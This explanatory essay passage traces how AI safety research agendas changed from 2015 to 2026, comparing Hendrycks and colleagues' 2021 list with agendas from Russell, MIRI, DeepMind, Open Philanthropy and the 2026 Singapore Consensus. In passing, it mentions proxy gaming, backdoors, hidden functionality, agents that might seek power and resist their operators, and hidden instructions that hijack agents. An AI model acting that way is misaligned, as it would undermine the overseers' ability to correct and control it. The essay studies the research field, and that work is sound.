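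Large models do not stand out in the marks either. Hidden functionality, which includes emergent capabilities, has the same marks as value learning and proxy gaming. Anomaly detection, which Hendrycks had studied since 2016, has a higher total.

Transparency is the clearest case of selection by marginal value. Hendrycks told the Alignment Newsletter that the paper picks out specific transparency problems that are more tractable and neglected, rather than calling broadly for interpretability. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* later gives transparency marks of 3, 1 and 1, and mentions the criticism that tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US military's research agency, had produced nothing solid. Hendrycks also suspected that low tractability was why researchers now neglected inverse reinforcement learning, a once very popular approach that tries to infer what people want from what they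 do.

### Safety research that leaves capabilities alone

The 2022 post adds a criterion that the 2021 ratings lack. It selects areas where researchers can avoid "capabilities externalities", which are general improvements in AI capabilities that result from safety work. For each area, the post discusses how much general progress in capabilities would help with the problem, and how much working on the problem would speed up that progress.

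Adversarial robustness in vision can be improved without improving general capabilities, because adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. Honesty is easier to separate from capability than truthfulness is. A model can be honest without knowing much, but it becomes more truthful partly by knowing more, so training for truthfulness also trains for capability.

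This criterion applies to scalable oversight. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* argues against modelling "task preferences", such as which of two summaries a person likes better, because people prefer smarter models, so training on their choices rewards general ability. It recommends modelling more lasting values, such as wellbeing and impartiality. If Hendrycks already held this view in 2021, it would explain why the agenda discusses value learning at length but omits the work on human preferences and summaries. This is a guess, because the evidence dates from a year later and comes from only one of the agenda's four authors. GPT-3 is still a worse explanation for the omission, since larger language models made human feedback more useful.

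A serious drawback of the criterion is that it counts against the method that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the most visible success of alignment research in those years. A company that releases a model needs it to do what people ask, and it is not obvious that safety researchers gain anything by leaving others to train models to do this.

Side effects became less prominent in 2022 for an unrelated reason. Several of the methods from 2020 reward an agent for keeping its options open, and the post warns that current methods of this kind might also increase power-seeking. Keeping its options open gives an agent a reason not to break a vase it could later put flowers in, but may also make it better able to resist its operators. Proxy gaming lost its own heading because, according to the post, it looked like adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and the search for emergent functionality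 applied to sequential decisions. None of these reasons has much to do with model size.

### The authors' earlier publications

At least nine of the twelve problems in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" involve subjects on which one or more of its authors had already published. For six of the nine, that work predates GPT-3. Steinhardt and Schulman co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which covered reward hacking and side effects, the forerunners of proxy gaming and unintended consequences. Other papers covered robustness to unusual inputs, adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and calibration, which is part of the representative outputs problem. For the remaining three problems, backdoors, value learning and translating values into action, the relevant papers date from 2020 and 2021.

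Emergent capabilities fit this pattern less well. The closest earlier work is *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), a test of 57 subjects that Hendrycks and Steinhardt co-wrote. It measures abilities its designers thought to ask about, whereas the agenda concerns abilities nobody has thought to test. The authors had also published little on forecasting or value clarification.

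A publication record is ambiguous evidence, because researchers usually work on what they already consider important. The agenda also doesn't reflect the four authors' interests equally. It leaves out the research on human preferences at OpenAI, Schulman's company, and the headings added since 2016 follow the research of Hendrycks and Carlini much more closely.

Hendrycks and colleagues probably knew about the work their paper leaves out. They thank Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, who soon afterwards studied reward models with Schulman, for feedback on the paper. Hendrycks also told the Alignment Newsletter that readers often made opposite suggestions, with some thinking certain alignment problems were unimportant and others thinking the same problems were the most critical. He and his co-authors tried to include most research directions, so it is more puzzling that the paper has no heading for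 oversight.

### Agendas before and after GPT-3

Other groups' agendas help to separate these explanations, because they had different authors and some of them appeared long before GPT-3.

In 2015, Russell and colleagues divided research on robust AI into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system satisfies its formal requirements, and validity concerns whether a system that satisfies them still behaves badly. Security concerns deliberate manipulation, and control concerns how people can correct a system once it is running. Security was a main heading a year before Amodei and colleagues set it aside, so its inclusion in 2021 was partly a return to an older, broader view of the field.

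A second agenda from 2016 came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), republished as a book chapter in 2020, discusses two obstacles: specifying the right objective, and avoiding harm when the objective is not quite what the designer intended. It divides the work into eight areas. The first one listed in MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), is "inductive ambiguity identification", which means training a system to notice and report cases that its training does not settle. This is close to the role the 2021 paper describes for anomaly detectors. The agenda also covers how to train agents whose actions overseers can meaningfully assess, and how to discourage side effects.

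Monitoring, as a research topic, is also older than GPT-3. Mallah's 2017 map of the field for the Future of Life Institute uses it as a heading for transparency, interpretability and detailed audit trails. In 2018, DeepMind's safety team published a scheme made up of specification, robustness and assurance, the last of which covers monitoring and controlling a system in operation. Leike and colleagues' 2018 agenda on reward modelling focuses on reinforcement learning, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that it also stresses adversarial training and uncertainty estimation. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's long commentary on research directions appeared in 2020, the same year as GPT-3, and considers safety when a system has several stakeholders.

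In late 2021, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on aligning deep learning systems and named four directions for them. The table lists the main subjects of each agenda.

| Agenda | Main subjects | Overlap with the 2021 list |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Verification, validity, security, control; also machine ethics and economic effects | Adversarial robustness, value learning |
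| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Objectives and unintended effects, including ambiguous cases, oversight and limited impact | Anomaly detection, unintended consequences |
| Mallah, 2017 | Includes monitoring, with transparency and interpretability | Monitoring |
| DeepMind, 2018 | Specification, robustness, assurance | Robustness, monitoring |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Reward modelling; also adversarial training and uncertainty | Adversarial robustness, calibration |
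| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Many directions, including several stakeholders | Value learning, in part |
| Open Philanthropy, late 2021 | Measuring and forecasting risks, human feedback, interpretability, honest and truthful AI | Emergent capabilities, representative outputs |

Judging by the dates, large models did not introduce robustness and monitoring as headings in safety agendas, nor did they first make attackers a concern in the field. The evidence from 2015 to 2017 is the clearest, because smaller pretrained language models were already appearing in 2018.

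Of the two lists from late 2021, Open Philanthropy's kept human feedback and interpretability as separate directions, while the one by Hendrycks and colleagues gave neither a heading. A difference in funding is unlikely to explain this, since Hendrycks held an Open Philanthropy fellowship at the time. Both lists gave a prominent place to honest models and to measuring or predicting what models might do, which were not main headings in the earlier agendas. Large models are the most plausible cause of this change, since a model like GPT-3 both produces claims and can have abilities that its designers did not plan.

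### A warning about paradigm changes

In 2018, a participant in an Open Philanthropy workshop on AI safety argued that a change in technology could make much of the safety research of the time irrelevant. The argument concerned work on problems such as supervising reward-based learning and preventing side effects. Researchers often justified this work by saying that it would later help with far more powerful systems.

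The argument drew on the history of transport. New York in the 1890s had more than 100,000 horses, and their manure threatened public health. A sensible engineer of the time might have devoted a career to removing it. Cars then made the problem disappear and brought new ones, such as exhaust fumes. Collisions were a danger in both periods, but today's remedies, such as airbags, have little in common with those for runaway horses. Safety researchers therefore risk choosing a problem that will vanish, or choosing a lasting problem but developing a remedy that works only for current technology.

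The sceptic listed features of machine learning that might not last, including training a system before deploying it, gradient-based learning, separate tasks with their own objectives, and actions whose effects the designer specifies in advance. Steinhardt and Christiano were among the readers who suggested that safety research might still apply if these features disappeared.

Two years later, GPT-3 challenged the argument but did not make it obsolete. It weakened the idea of separate tasks, because one model could do many of them. Later agents with access to computers weakened the idea of actions with known effects. But developers still train neural networks using gradients, and still do most of the training before deployment.

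Work on scalable reward specification carried over best to large models, although the warning had singled it out as a problem that a new paradigm might make irrelevant. Learning from human preferences went from simulated robots to commercial language models within five years. Penalties on side effects carried over less well. Agents that use computers can still do collateral damage, but the penalties are hard to apply to them.

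Safe exploration shows that researchers may also abandon a problem too soon. It looked outdated when the leading models learned from stored text, but became urgent again when developers began to train agents with live tools. Hendrycks thought it might be too hasty to write an agenda shortly after a paradigm shift. In this case, waiting a year did not help, even though OpenAI had already combined pretraining with reinforcement learning in its 2020 work on summaries.

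### Which headings lasted

By 2025, large language models (LLMs) had become the usual subject of safety research. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities, has a separate category for "safety in non-LLM systems". In 2016, that category would have covered nearly the whole field. Large models therefore greatly influenced what safety researchers study, even where the names of the problems are older.

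*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, and others, 2026) provides a broader check. It followed a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its main parts cover risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control, and societal resilience. They are organized by stages in a system's life rather than by types of failure, so the lack of a heading for a problem is weak evidence that the problem has lost importance.

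Much of the 2021 list is still recognisable in the report's priorities, which include tests of dangerous abilities, defences against hidden instructions that hijack agents, monitoring of systems in use, and ways to make models reliably forget hazardous knowledge. Societal resilience became a main part only in the 2026 edition, after a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Like systemic safety, it extends beyond the model and includes AI tools that favour defenders in cybersecurity, but it is broader because it also covers incident reporting and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The report has no heading for machines that do moral philosophy or for forecasting tools for leaders.

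Oversight has returned as a harder problem. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, so people may struggle to understand the system of oversight itself. Casper and Mindermann call for methods to verify that system. A companion report on agents also lists human oversight among its ten principles, along with interruptibility and giving an agent no more access than it needs. The main report recommends keeping agents in controlled environments to contain their mistakes, which is close to the bounded exploration of 2016.

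Some headings use even older wording. Verification, validation and control all appear in the 2026 contents list, much as they did in the 2015 agenda. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark co-wrote that agenda and sat on the 2026 steering committee, so authorship may also explain part of this continuity. Hendrycks is one of the contributors, but there are so many that he is unlikely to have determined which of his problems lasted.
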